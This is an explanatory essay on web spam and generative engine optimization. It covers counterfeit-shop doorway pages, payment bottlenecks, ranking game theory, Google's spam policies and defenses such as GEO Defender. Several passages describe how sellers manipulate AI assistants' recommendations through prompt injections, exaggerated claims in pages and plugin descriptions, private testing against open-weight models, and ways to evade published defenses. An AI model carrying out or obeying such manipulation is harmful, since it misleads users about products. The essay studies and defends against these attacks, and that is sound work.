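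The sellers relied on doorway pages, many of them on hacked sites, which ranked in Google and sent visitors to a shop. From November 2013 to July 2014, the researchers collected search results for 16 brands and product types and found 2.7 million that led to counterfeit shops through 27,000 doorway sites. A classifier attributed 58% of these results to 52 campaigns. On average, most of a campaign's results appeared within a period of 51 days, so a countermeasure that took two months would often come too late.

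To count orders, the researchers started a purchase at a shop each week, noted the order number, and left at the payment page. Because the shops numbered their orders consecutively, a rise from 1,000 to 1,070 in a week meant that customers had started at most 70 orders. Some of those customers would also have left without paying, so the method is better for tracking changes in demand than for measuring sales.

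In the four campaigns that Wang and colleagues examined most closely, orders rose and fell with the number of search results that led to the shops. In the clearest case, a campaign they called KEY, most of the doorway pages dropped out of Google's top 100 in December 2013, and Google labelled half of the remaining ones as hacked. Orders slowed soon afterwards, and the shops later stopped processing purchases. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether Google had demoted the pages, the labels had put people off or the operators had stopped promoting the pages.

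Removing results only from the first page may not have been enough to reduce orders. In March 2014 another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost no results in the top ten but hundreds in the top 100, and orders at its shops stayed high.

**Warning labels.** Google added the line "This site may be hacked" to some results, but users could still click through. It usually labelled only a site's home page, while the spammers' doorways were often on other pages. Only 2.5% of the results leading to counterfeit shops carried the label. The researchers judged it ineffective overall, but this reflects how rarely Google applied the label more than how shoppers react to a warning.

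Brand owners can ask a court for control of a shop's domain. Seizing a domain costs 50 to 100 times as much as registering a new one and takes days or weeks, so brand owners usually wait until they can seize hundreds at once. A new domain costs a few dollars and can rank in search within 24 hours, and a single handbag sale earns enough to buy dozens. Many campaigns also had several shops selling the same goods, and could redirect visitors from the surviving doorway pages to a different shop.

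Demotion therefore seems to have hurt sellers most. It reduces the number of visitors to every shop that depends on the demoted pages, and the search company can do it without going to court. A seizure takes one shop offline but leaves its search rankings in place for the next shop. However, the evidence for demotion is only a correlation in four campaigns. The researchers found that both methods disrupted some sellers but were too slow and incomplete to stop the trade.

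### Three banks

A shop that loses its domain can buy another within minutes, but it cannot stay in business without card payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the resource that spammers would find hardest to replace. They studied email spam, which reaches customers differently from web spam but depends on similar services once somebody clicks.

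One of their purchases shows how many services a sale could involve. A network of hijacked computers sent an email advertising Viagra. Its link led to a Russian domain and a shop on a server in Brazil, with a payment page on a server in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and ten days later the pills arrived from India.

The researchers gathered nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, and made more than 100 purchases of medicines, replica goods and software. They worked out how much of the spam each company could disrupt by withdrawing its services. One Russian registrar had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but the spammers could easily switch to any of hundreds of other registrars for less than $1 per domain. Web hosting was just as easy to replace.

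Banks were harder to replace. Three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. Few banks knowingly accept such business, and opening a new merchant account takes days or weeks. When the researchers repeated their purchases over the next four months, many sellers still used the same bank. Those that had switched nearly always went to another bank seen in the first round of purchases, and only one new bank appeared.

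Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks on such a list. Investigators could keep the list current with a modest number of test purchases, and could add a bank faster than a seller could open an account elsewhere. In the break-even model, refusing these payments brings the share of people who buy close to zero for every advertisement, including those that filters miss. The study identified the sellers' banks as the bottleneck, but it didn't test whether refusing payments would work.

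The same bottleneck may exist in search spam. When Wang and colleagues bought goods from 16 counterfeit shops, three banks processed the payments. That is a small sample, and payment processing could have been less concentrated across thousands of shops.

Blocking payments is much harder to justify when the product is legal. Levchenko and colleagues saw a problem with herbal remedies, which were largely unregulated. Most of the placements that *GEOHunter* traced promote ordinary goods such as bicycles and cat food. The makers of these goods have normal bank accounts and many honest sales, and a bank cannot tell which customers bought because of a planted article.

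### When optimization helps the reader

A legal product may also deserve the attention its seller pays for. Search engines measure quality imperfectly and sometimes rank a worse site above a better one. If the better site gains more from each visitor, its owner has more reason to pay for optimization, which can correct the ranking.

In another invented example, the top position brings a shop 100 extra visitors, and moving from second place to first costs $100 in optimization. The good shop earns $2 per visitor because its customers are satisfied and return. The bad shop earns 50 cents. When the search engine wrongly ranks the bad shop first, the good shop can spend $100 to gain $200. When the ranking is right, the bad shop would have to spend $100 to gain $50, so it doesn't, and optimization improves the results overall.

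If the two shops' earnings are reversed, the bad shop pays to overturn every correct ranking. If both earn $2, both pay for optimization, their efforts cancel out, and the search engine's original mistakes remain. The money is wasted unless the optimization also makes the pages more useful.

The outcome thus depends on whether better products also earn more per visitor. They often do when customers return, talk to each other or can get a refund. But fake antivirus software earned far more per visitor than the advertising pages because it deceived people, and counterfeit handbags sold for more than ten times their production cost. The outcome also depends on whether both sides will use the same methods. If an honest company rewrites its product page but refuses to buy false reviews, only the worse company benefits from them.

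For AI answers, this suggests treating accurate product information differently from invented endorsements. An agent can use true specifications to tell products apart, even when good and bad companies both publish them. If anyone can buy endorsements, the agent can learn from them only which companies were willing to pay.

### What GEO services charge and promise

Little reliable information about GEO prices is public. *GEOHunter* cites a March 2026 Securities Times article headlined "Poisoning an AI model for 9.9 yuan" (less than $2). The article describes firms that charge a fee to distribute a client's text to a dozen content platforms and promise that the client will become the assistant's answer. The price in the headline shows how cheaply someone can enter the market, but not what a campaign lasting months would cost.

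The articles themselves are cheap to produce. The researchers found 478 title templates that each appeared in at least ten placements. The most common, a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. A firm that reuses text this way spreads the writing cost over many articles.

If every article did cost 9.9 yuan, the bicycle maker's 1,185 placements would have cost about 11,700 yuan. At a hypothetical margin of 600 yuan per bicycle, 20 extra sales over more than two years would pay for them. So few extra sales could easily go unnoticed in the company's sales figures, but it is just as possible that the placements earned nothing.

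The value of a recommendation is even less certain than its price. In the first example it was 20 cents per answer, because 2% of users bought and each sale had a $10 margin. The prices that Moore and colleagues collected offer a rough comparison. Around 2010, advertisers paid an average of 97 cents for a click on popular search terms, and a large commission network paid websites about 26 cents for each visitor they sent to a shop. A user who follows an assistant's recommendation may be readier to buy than someone who clicks an advertisement, but many people who read an answer never visit the shop.

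Repeat business is some evidence that clients think the service is worth the money. Of the 320 lesser-known clients in the network, 57% had at least three separate campaigns. Among clients with 50 or more placements, a client's longest campaign typically lasted 196 days. But a company may renew because its agency sends encouraging reports, or because its competitors also buy placements. It may not know how the agency distributes its articles.

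GEO firms also use the method to promote themselves. In the network, 264 accounts have published 2,628 placements advertising GEO services since 2025. When the researchers asked AI assistants to recommend a GEO firm, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network promoted, and one firm appeared in 17. Such results would help a firm sell its services, though the firms named may also be the ones that get the most publicity by ordinary means.

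A screenshot of a favourable answer does not show that an assistant names a client consistently. When the researchers put the same question to the same assistant three times, the answers either all named the client or all omitted it in only 71% of cases. A GEO firm can repeat a question until the client appears, then show the client that answer. Clients that published more were not named more often, and the researchers concluded that placements produce results less consistently than their sellers advertise.

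The researchers recorded what assistants cited and said, but not what anyone bought. The closest evidence on sales comes from the fake reviews on Amazon, where sales rank improved by about 16% for products whose purchased reviews stayed up. Those reviews appeared on the page where people placed their orders, while a placement first has to get into an assistant's answer and then persuade someone to look for the product. A client could find out more by promoting a random selection of its products and comparing their sales with those of the rest.

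### One answer instead of ten links

At the click rates in the experiment that Moore and colleagues relied on, 1,000 searches would bring 430 visits to the first search result and 170 to the second. If an assistant recommends only one product, the runner-up gets nothing. A seller just below the top would then have much more to gain from manipulation, and companies might bid up the price of placements until most of the profit went to the GEO firms.

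However, an assistant's answer can usually include more than one brand. In the second set of questions in *GEOHunter*, 52% of the answers named the client and 68% named the category leader, so at least 20% named both. The answers also changed between attempts, so a weaker brand may appear in some of them.

Filtering is also more effective when the answer is short. MOONKIS apparently continued to get orders from search results that few people would scroll down to see. An AI answer has no fifth page of results, so a product that the assistant leaves out loses nearly all the exposure it would have had in that conversation, though the user may still find it by opening one of the sources.

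### When the agent makes the purchase

If agents make purchases for users, the share of users who buy can rise sharply. In the first example, 20 answers a day produced an average of 0.4 sales. Suppose instead that two of the 20 users let their agents complete the purchase, and the agents choose the promoted product. The article then earns $20 a day and pays for itself in two and a half days. If the platform takes ten days to remove it, the seller makes a profit of $150 instead of a $10 loss.

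The seller would also find it harder to tell what led to a sale. When a person clicks a link, the seller can often tell which page they came from, and commission networks depend on this tracking. An agent may read a dozen pages and then order directly from the seller, who sees the order, and perhaps which agent placed it, but not which article influenced the choice. A seller with hundreds of placements could not tell which ones had worked, so it might keep paying for all of them or stop altogether.

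The company that runs the agent is in a much better position because it can record which pages the agent read, what it bought and whether the user returned the product. If purchases based on certain sources led to unusually many returns, the company could give those sources less weight. It would need many purchases to see the pattern, and few people so far let an assistant complete one. Users who are satisfied with a mediocre product would also not return it, so returns would expose a fictional wristband much sooner than an overrated one.

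## How spammers and filters adapt to each other

If an AI company distrusted sources whose recommendations led to many returned purchases, sellers would have a reason to make returns difficult, for example by charging a fee. Fewer people would then return bad products, and the company would learn less from the return rate. Search engines have repeatedly had the same problem. When they reward a signal that predicts quality, site operators manufacture it, and it stops predicting quality.

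### How a signal wears out

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pages on a topic are good, and that 80% of the good pages list their references, compared with 10% of the bad ones. A page with references then has a two-thirds chance of being good (160 of 240), so a search engine ranks such pages higher. The owners of bad pages respond by adding references. Once 60% of the bad pages have them, a page with references has only a 25% chance of being good (160 of 640), barely better than the 20% for a page picked at random. At 80%, references no longer help the engine tell good pages from bad. Meanwhile, it keeps demoting the 40 good pages without references.

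Ranking signals are subject to what economists call Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. How fast this happens depends on how hard the signal is to fake. Anyone can easily repeat a word on a page, but a spammer who wants a link from a university has to persuade somebody or break into the site. The most durable signals are much harder for a bad page to acquire than for a good one. For example, an honest shop builds up years of customers by trading, while a scammer has to buy or imitate that history.

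Filters also become less effective as spammers change the patterns the filters were trained to detect. For example, the promotional accounts in *GEOHunter* used far fewer ranked lists within months of the Apollo-9 broadcast.

### Penguin's release dates

Until September 2016, Google's link-spam filter, Penguin, reassessed sites only when Google released a new version. The first version came out in April 2012, followed by others in May and October of both 2012 and 2013, in October 2014, and in September 2016. A site owner who removed every bad link the day after the October 2014 release therefore had to wait nearly two years for a reassessment. Since the 2016 release, Penguin has run continuously, and a site's standing can change soon after Google's crawler revisits the pages involved.

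The long wait hurt honest businesses more than it hurt spammers. A company whose marketing agency had bought links without its knowledge could not easily give up its name and web address, while a spammer could abandon the penalized domain and start another. New spam could also escape Penguin until the next release, although Google had other ways to catch it.

But a fast filter helps spammers learn what it detects. Suppose a spammer builds eight test sites, each with a different linking pattern, to see which patterns Google detects. With a continuous filter, the spammer may find out within weeks, then refine the undetected patterns and test again several times a year. Under the old schedule, the spammer could run only one round of tests per release.

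On the other hand, the old releases gave spammers unusually clear results. When a site's traffic collapsed on the day of a Penguin release, the owner knew why. The effects of a continuous filter are harder to separate from other changes in the rankings. In 2016, Google also made detection less visible by discounting bad links instead of demoting the whole site. If a bought link does nothing, the buyer can't tell whether Google ignored it or the link was too weak to matter. A search engine can therefore update quickly without revealing much to spammers, as long as it doesn't impose an obvious penalty for each offence.

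### What can stay secret

Google has kept the signals behind Penguin and Panda secret for the same reason. The secrecy also forces honest site owners to guess what they did wrong and makes it harder for researchers to check Google's claims.

Secrecy protects an AI agent less well than it protects a search engine. To test a page on a search engine, a spammer has to publish it and wait for a crawler. To test how a page affects a language model's output, the spammer can paste the text into the model alongside competing pages, and repeat this thousands of times before publishing. If the model is open-weight, its developer cannot see these attempts.

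The search step is harder to test privately, but it can be predictable. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) found that, for most of their questions, Microsoft's assistant Bing Copilot searched for the same terms and found the same pages each time, and it read the pages in nearly the order Bing ranked them. In half of the searches, it also read at least one page from outside Bing's top ten. A seller could learn the search terms by asking the assistant for a recommendation, then optimize a page for them without having to reach the top of Bing's ranking.

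An assistant could show users which sentence on which page led it to recommend a product, and they might then notice if the reason was absurd. Nestaas and colleagues point out that this would also show attackers which text influences the model's recommendations.

### Ranking as a game

Anyone can see which page ranks first, even when the ranking rule is secret. Game theorists have studied how publishers use that information. In their models, publishers are the players, the pages they write are their moves, and the ranking rule determines whose page ranks first.

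Search engines usually order pages by how likely they are to be relevant, a rule researchers call the probability ranking principle. This works well for a fixed set of pages, but Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland proved that it can be a poor choice when publishers rewrite their pages in response to the rankings, and that adding some randomness to the rankings can serve users better.

In an invented example, 60% of the people who search for "jaguar" want the car and 40% want the animal. Three equally skilled publishers each write one page and care only about ranking first. If the engine ranks by relevance, a page about the car always beats one about the animal, so all three write about the car. Each ranks first a third of the time, and the 40% of users who want the animal find nothing about it.

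Now suppose the engine puts a page about the animal first in 40% of searches, whenever one exists. A publisher who switches to the animal comes first 40% of the time instead of 33%, so one of them switches. The other two share the remaining 60% and have no reason to follow. Every user can now find a suitable page among the results, but the top result suits only 52% instead of 60%. The example exaggerates the problem, since a real publisher would also value visits from lower positions and might write about the animal anyway.

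Ranking by relevance can also keep publishers changing their pages indefinitely. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) studies publishers who want to rank first but also stay close to what they originally wrote. Under relevance ranking, competition among them often fails to reach a pure equilibrium, a state in which no publisher can gain by changing only their own page.

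Suppose first place is worth 9 points to each of two publishers, and each edit to the original page subtracts 2. The page with more edits wins. One publisher makes one edit and earns 7. The rival makes two and earns 5, the first publisher goes to three and earns 3, and the rival goes to four and earns 1. Five edits would subtract 10, more than first place is worth, so the first publisher gives up and restores the original page. The rival now needs only one edit to win, so it drops back to one, and the contest starts again. Madmon and colleagues show that such instability harms users in the long run, and they propose two families of ranking rules that do not rank strictly by relevance.

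People behave much as the theory predicts. Raifer and colleagues (2017) used game theory to explain why publishers copy pages that ranked highly in the past, and ran ranking competitions among human authors. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) reports the same copying in competitions where each page had to rank for several searches. Copying the winner makes sense for a publisher who doesn't know the ranking rule, because the winning page has the features that the rule ranks highly. Copying also quickly makes those features less useful for ranking, because the losing pages soon have them too.

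Copying is not necessarily spam. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026), like earlier work in this line, considers only edits that preserve a page's quality, so the instability does not depend on spam.

Researchers have tested parts of this contest with language models. In the Amazon test by Jin and colleagues, one model wrote the text and others ranked the products, but only one of the ten sellers revised its listing. Nestaas and colleagues studied what happens when competitors respond.

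### When every seller attacks

Nestaas and colleagues define a preference manipulation attack as text, on a web page or in a plugin's description, crafted to make a language model favour the attacker's product over competing products. A plugin is an add-on service that a model can call, for example to fetch news. They tested Bing Copilot, the search assistant Perplexity, and plugin selection by GPT-4 and Claude 3.

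For the search tests, the researchers put 50 pages about invented products, such as cameras and books, on their own website. They usually told the assistants to look there, so the attacks did not have to affect which pages were retrieved. Without an attack, Copilot recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time and real cameras from brands such as Nikon 57.9% of the time. With an attack, it recommended the invented camera 59.4% of the time. In the plugin tests, an attack made a news plugin up to 7.2 times as likely as its competitors to be chosen.

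Most of these attacks were prompt injections, which today's models resist much better. Microsoft has also strengthened Copilot since the researchers reported the problem. Some attacks, however, contained no command. In the plugin tests, merely praising a plugin had little effect, but wildly exaggerated claims about it or its competitors worked.

An attacker can therefore also gain by discrediting others. Ordinary search offers no direct way to push a competitor down. In a 2024 preprint of their paper, Nestaas and colleagues mention that an attacker can instead promote the competitor with forbidden methods and hope that the search engine punishes it. Triggering a punishment is harder when the engine just ignores bad links, as Penguin now does.

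To test joint attacks, Nestaas and colleagues asked for a recommendation among four competing products and increased the number of attacking pages from none to four. As more sellers attacked, every product was recommended less often. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks. The researchers call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller gains by attacking, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if nobody had attacked.

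Their charts show more complicated results. The charts include an undefined number for each additional attacker. In the table, this number is assumed to be the change, in percentage points, in a seller's own recommendation rate when that seller joins the attackers.

| System | First to attack | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 0 | +32 | +28 | −16 |
| Perplexity, default model | 0 | +26 | +41 | −5 |
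| Perplexity, Mistral Large | +18 | +29 | +28 | −32 |
| Perplexity, Claude 3 Opus | −5 | +17 | −7 | −99 |

If this reading is right, attacking is not always the best choice, because the last honest seller would do better to stay honest in all four systems. The first attacker also gained nothing on Copilot, probably because Copilot already recommended nearly every product when nobody attacked. But the attack lowered competitors' recommendation rates, and when the Perplexity models recommended only one book, it was almost always an attacker's. So a seller who wants to be the only recommendation has a stronger reason to start attacking than one who just wants to be included.

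### The payoff table

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, analyses a simpler contest in which two sellers of identical products can each attack the search engine. If neither attack succeeds, they share the market equally. If only one succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a smaller market, because contradictory or poor answers drive users away.

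Suppose two sellers split a market worth 100 equally, unless exactly one of them attacks successfully and takes all of it. An attack costs 5 and succeeds 40% of the time, and if both sellers' attacks succeed, the market loses half its value. A lone attacker earns 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 − 5 = 65 on average, and the honest seller earns 0.6 × 50 = 30. If both attack, each earns 0.16 × 25 + 0.24 × 100 + 0.36 × 50 − 5 = 41. The table gives seller A's earnings first.

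| | B stays honest | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays honest** | 50, 50 | 30, 65 |
| **A attacks** | 65, 30 | 41, 41 |

If B is honest, A earns 65 by attacking and 50 by staying honest. If B attacks, A earns 41 by attacking and 30 by staying honest. A therefore attacks either way, and B does the same, so each earns 41 instead of the 50 they would earn if both stayed honest.

A large enough penalty removes the dilemma. If the platform catches one attack in five and takes away 80 each time, the expected cost of an attack rises from 5 to 21. Honesty then earns more than attacking whether the other seller is honest (50 against 49) or attacks (30 against 25). A smaller penalty may only reduce the number of attackers. If the expected cost is 17, attacking still pays when the other seller is honest, but not when the other seller attacks.

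Repeated dealings can have the same effect. Suppose each seller stays honest until the other attacks, and then attacks forever. The first attack gains 15 at once (65 − 50) but loses 9 in every later period (50 − 41). Staying honest is worthwhile if a seller values the next period's earnings at 62.5% or more of the same earnings today. If the victim retaliates only once, the threshold rises to 75%. An established company that plans month by month would easily meet either threshold.

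However, sellers can only punish an attack they can see. Hu assumes that after every period each seller learns what the other did, but acknowledges that real sellers see only rankings, citations and traffic. A seller who loses a recommendation can't tell whether a competitor planted false reviews or improved its product. Retaliation also does little to deter someone who sells a product for two months and returns under another name. The products in the model are identical, so a user loses nothing when an attack changes which one is recommended. In real markets, users can end up with a worse product even if the sellers' combined earnings never fall.

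### When a weaker attack pays more

Hu also finds that making attacks less successful can sometimes encourage them, because a war between the sellers becomes less destructive and they have less reason to avoid one. Suppose an attack costs only 2, earnings in the next period are worth 70% of earnings today, and the other terms stay the same. If attacks succeed 80% of the time, the first attacker gains 38 at once but loses 18 in every later period. Those losses come to 42 in today's terms, so the attack isn't worth it. If a defense halves the success rate to 40%, the immediate gain falls to 18, but the later losses fall to 6 a period, or 14 in total in today's terms, so the attack makes a profit of 4.

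At a success rate of 10%, attacking loses money again, so a strong enough defense still works in this example. A moderate defense may have no effect, though, if sellers can choose how strong an attack to launch. The most profitable attack here succeeds about 43% of the time, so a filter that caps success at 60% doesn't affect it.

The paradox arises only if sellers had been staying honest for fear of retaliation. The trade in links, reviews and placements suggests that this fear deters few of them. Where sellers already attack, a lower success rate reduces what they earn.

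### A defense against rewritten pages

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense against what it calls malicious GEO. The paper considers pages that someone has rewritten to suit a language model's preferences without changing the facts. Such a page contains no command or false statement for a filter to find.

Their system, GEO Defender, works in two stages. First, a small model reorders ten candidate pages and passes the best five to the assistant. The researchers trained this model on pairs of pages to rank a rewritten page below its original or below a different good page. Second, the assistant receives written rules for judging sources. Under these rules, the assistant can use a source normally, keep it only as a fallback or ignore it. A language model wrote them by comparing cases where the assistant had avoided a rewritten page with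 cases where it had used one or had wrongly rejected a good page. The assistant needs no retraining.

Li and colleagues built both stages from 36 cases, made with three GEO methods. They then tested the system on 88 new questions with seven methods, four of which were not used to build it. Each of the 616 test cases had one rewritten page among ten, and an attack succeeded if the answer cited that page. The table gives averages for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column compares the number of citations to other pages with the number when no page had been rewritten.

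| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Citations to other pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Filter for unusual wording | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| General warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The wording filter flagged 2.4% of the rewritten pages and 4.5% of the others, so it was more likely to remove a good page than a rewritten one. On GPT-5.5, either stage of GEO Defender alone cut the attacks' success rate from 45% to about 10%, and the two together cut it to 5%. Answer quality, as scored by a model, showed almost no change on average.

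These results show that the system can recognize rewritten pages, but they show less about whether it protects users. Without a defense, the rewritten page reached the top five in 56% of cases, compared with 50% for a page picked at random. The models then cited nearly all the rewritten pages they received, but they may have cited the original versions almost as often. Li and colleagues don't report that comparison. The rewriting also preserved the facts, so citing a rewritten page did not necessarily mislead anyone.

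The bigger risk is to honest publishers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that good pages also have the statistics, references and authoritative tone that GEO adds. If a health-software firm used a GEO tool to present accurate product information, the defense might demote its page along with a manipulator's. Rewritten pages were also rare in the test. If eight of ten pages on a topic had been rewritten with such a tool, the system would have to choose mostly among pages it had learned to avoid.

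The researchers also did not test the defense against an attacker who knew about it, so the 6.2% attack success rate does not reflect how attackers might adapt. The defense handled the four rewriting methods it was not trained on, but nobody had designed those methods to evade it. The code is public, so an attacker could run the first stage privately and revise a page until it passed. The attacker could also read the rules for the second stage, or recreate similar ones. Rules learned from one model worked well on the others, keeping attack success rates between 4% and 9%. This saves defenders effort but may also let a single evasion work on several assistants.

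### What each defender can see

Li and colleagues assume that the defender can reorder pages and write the model's instructions, but cannot change the model itself. This is realistic for a company that builds an agent on someone else's model. If the company also buys its search results, it has much less evidence about spam than a search engine does.

| | Search engine | Agent developer with bought-in search |
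|---|---|---|
| Pages it can compare | Its whole index, with links and copies | The pages or extracts retrieved for each question |
| What users reveal | Which results they open and how soon they come back | Follow-up questions, complaints and the few sources they open |
| What it can do about spam | Demote or remove a site for every search | Ignore a page or block a site in its own product |
| How attackers can test it | Publish a page and wait for the crawler | Try the text privately on the same model |

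Search engine users unintentionally provide evidence of spam when they open a useless page, because they usually return to the results within seconds. If an agent reads the page instead, the user never sees it, and a plausible recommendation gives them nothing to react to. Developers therefore get weaker signals of new tricks and may take longer to notice them.

An agent developer has some advantages over a search engine. The agent can compare claims across pages and search again when something looks odd. A search engine would need too much computing power to do this for every page in its index. The developer can also change written rules in an afternoon, without the long waits between Penguin releases.

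The difference is smaller for companies that run both the search engine and the assistant. Google can check a page's links, copies and history before its assistant reads it, and OpenAI has its own index. A small developer depends on its search supplier for those checks and may not know which ones the supplier has made.

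## Penalties, laws and who can enforce them

A developer that buys its search results also relies on the supplier to punish spammers. Google detects violations of its spam policies with software and, where necessary, human review. Either can lead to a lower ranking or removal from the results.

| Penalty | Who applies it | What the site's owner learns | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted links | Software | Nothing | The owner earns other links |
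| Automatic demotion | Software | Only that traffic has fallen | The owner cleans up the site and waits, often for months |
| Manual action | A human reviewer | A notice in Search Console, Google's service for site owners | The owner fixes the problem and asks Google to reconsider |
| Removal from results | Either | A notice, if a reviewer was responsible | The same way, if at all |

Penalties can also escalate. If an owner opens a new subdomain or site to continue the same practices, Google may remove more of the owner's pages or exclude them from features such as Top Stories. Google can also lower the ranking of a site's other pages if the site receives many valid copyright complaints, and it applies similar demotions after complaints about defamation or counterfeit goods.

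### J.C. Penney and the throwaway domain

In February 2011 The New York Times reported that the American department-store chain J.C. Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". For "Samsonite carry on luggage", it ranked above Samsonite's own site. An expert the newspaper consulted found thousands of links to Penney's site, many on sites unrelated to its products.

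Google confirmed that the links broke its rules and took manual action. Within about two hours, Penney dropped from first place to 71st for the luggage search. Penney said it had not known about the links, and it dismissed its search consultants. The penalty lasted about three months. According to the newspaper, Google had acted against the site for violations three times before, but had not checked afterwards whether they had stopped.

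A large retailer usually has more to lose from such a penalty than it can gain from the links. Suppose a chain makes $1 million a month from search visitors, and bought links add $100,000 a month. If Google catches the chain and cuts off its search traffic for three months, the chain loses $3 million, while a year of cheating earns $1.2 million. Buying links pays only if Google has less than a 40% chance of catching the chain that year. Penney's history suggests that milder penalties did not deter it, or that nobody in charge knew what its consultants were doing.

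A spammer with a new domain, by contrast, has no established business to lose. If the domain costs $10, the links cost $500 and the site earns $2,000 before Google removes it, the spammer makes $1,490 even if Google catches every such site, and can start again for another $510. As in Friedman and Resnick's model, punishment fails when a new name costs almost nothing. Google's rule against starting again on a new site helps only if Google can tell that the same person is behind both sites.

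The accounts that publish placements in China seem to be disposable too. *GEOHunter* found that 56% of the main Bilibili accounts that started publishing in 2025 had posted no placement in the 60 days before the data ended, compared with 21% of older accounts. The operators also expanded mainly by adding accounts. The number of active accounts rose from 349 in 2024 to 850 in 2025, while the average output per account rose only from 54 placements to 62. Part of that growth may be overstated, because the researchers could not see accounts that had disappeared before they collected the data. Still, a platform is unlikely to hurt such an operation much by closing a few dozen accounts.

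The clients do have reputations to protect. But if Google penalized every brand that appeared in suspicious articles, it would encourage sellers to try to get their competitors punished, a tactic that Nestaas and colleagues mention.

### Google extends its rules to AI answers

Until May 2026, Google defined web spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems "into ranking content highly". Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* compares this with the new wording, which refers to "featuring content prominently" and adds attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search as an example of spam. AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, and AI Mode is its conversational search.

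Google's *Latest documentation updates* says Google made the change to make clear that its spam policies apply to all of Google Search. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google called the new wording a clarification of rules it already enforced. PPC Land also found no new rules in the change.

Even so, the new wording fits AI answers better. A planted article can get a brand into an answer without raising the ranking of the brand's own site, so it was debatable whether a definition based only on ranking covered such articles. But the added example covers only Google's own products, so it does not apply to a page designed solely to influence ChatGPT. Such a page may still break another of Google's rules, such as the one on scaled content.

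Gary Illyes of Google also advised strongly against buying or manipulating brand mentions to appear in AI answers, according to a LinkedIn post about a 15 May event in Sydney, relayed by Search Engine Roundtable (2026). A software company had recently begun advertising a way to automate buying such mentions, aimed at Google, ChatGPT and Claude. According to the post, Illyes and a colleague did not confirm that even genuine mentions help a brand in AI answers.

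A month later, Google updated its spam filters in all languages and countries, rolling out the June 2026 spam update from 24 to 26 June. Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (2026) notes that it was the second of the year and came with no new policies. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026) reports that it did not target bought links or rented sections of reputable sites, and that Google would not say what share of searches it affected.

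The update therefore shows little about how Google enforces the May wording. Comments from site owners are also of little help, because they are anecdotes from people with an interest in the outcome. Several owners who said they did not spam complained of lost traffic, and one reported a growing number of lists in which sites ranked themselves first.

Google released another spam update from 18 to 21 August, according to its *August 2026 spam update* (2026). GSQi's *Google’s August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), an analysis by a search consultancy, describes four sites that the update hit. One had generated large numbers of pages from templates and filled them out with AI-written text. It disappeared from the results for more than 200,000 searches. Another had 1.5 million pages in Google's index, most of them built from templates. It also had a section of what looked like genuine user contributions,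 but the losses extended across the site. The consultancy does not name the sites, and it inferred the reasons for their losses from what it saw on them.

Google also wants platforms to keep spam out of its index. In October 2026 it extended its guidance for sites that publish user-generated content (UGC) to tools that let people create shared pages, AI-generated output or web apps. Schwartz reports that Google advises these services to keep pages out of search by default if they are meant to be reached only through a direct link. They can do this with a noindex tag, which tells search engines not to list a page. Google also suggests watching for sudden jumps in the number of indexed pages, or for searches unrelated to the platform's purpose.

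Google's *Prevent user-generated spam on your site and platform* already recommended the same tag for posts by new users until they build a reputation. This protects AI agents better than nofollow does, because it keeps the whole post out of the search results where an agent might find it. As on review sites that hold back new accounts, honest newcomers bear much of the burden.

### What other AI developers do about sources

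Google publishes what it forbids and how site owners can appeal. It is harder to find out how other AI developers treat manipulated sources. A BBC article, *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026), reports that ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have begun to say in some answers that they are trying to weed out spam. The SEO commentator Lily Ray noticed that Google's AI answers to some shopping questions now more often advise people to check independent reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and Google did not answer the BBC's questions about these changes.

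A model's remark that it is avoiding spam is also weak evidence of a policy, because the remark may result from the developer's instructions, the model's training or what the model found in that search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out coordinated sources in the tests by Chen, Ren and colleagues, but those tests could not show whether Anthropic keeps a list of blocked sites or lets publishers challenge a decision.

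In its Bing guidelines, Microsoft forbids common forms of web spam and warns site owners that a page containing prompt injections aimed at Bing's language models may lose its ranking or disappear from the results. False reviews would have to fall under a more general rule. It is unclear whether Perplexity has comparable public rules for the pages it cites.

Harpreet Chatha, an SEO consultant, told the BBC that Google is "playing whack-a-mole" and that the tactics will move elsewhere. They may move to assistants whose developers enforce less, although many of these assistants draw on results from large search engines.

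### The European dispute over site reputation

In Europe, Google has had to give up one of its penalties in a dispute over its policy on site reputation abuse. Google announced the policy in March 2024 and widened it on 19 November that year, according to its changelog.

According to The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, publishers objected that Google was punishing normal ways to finance journalism, such as sponsored sections, product reviews with affiliate links and commercial partnerships. A manual action could remove one of these from search almost overnight.

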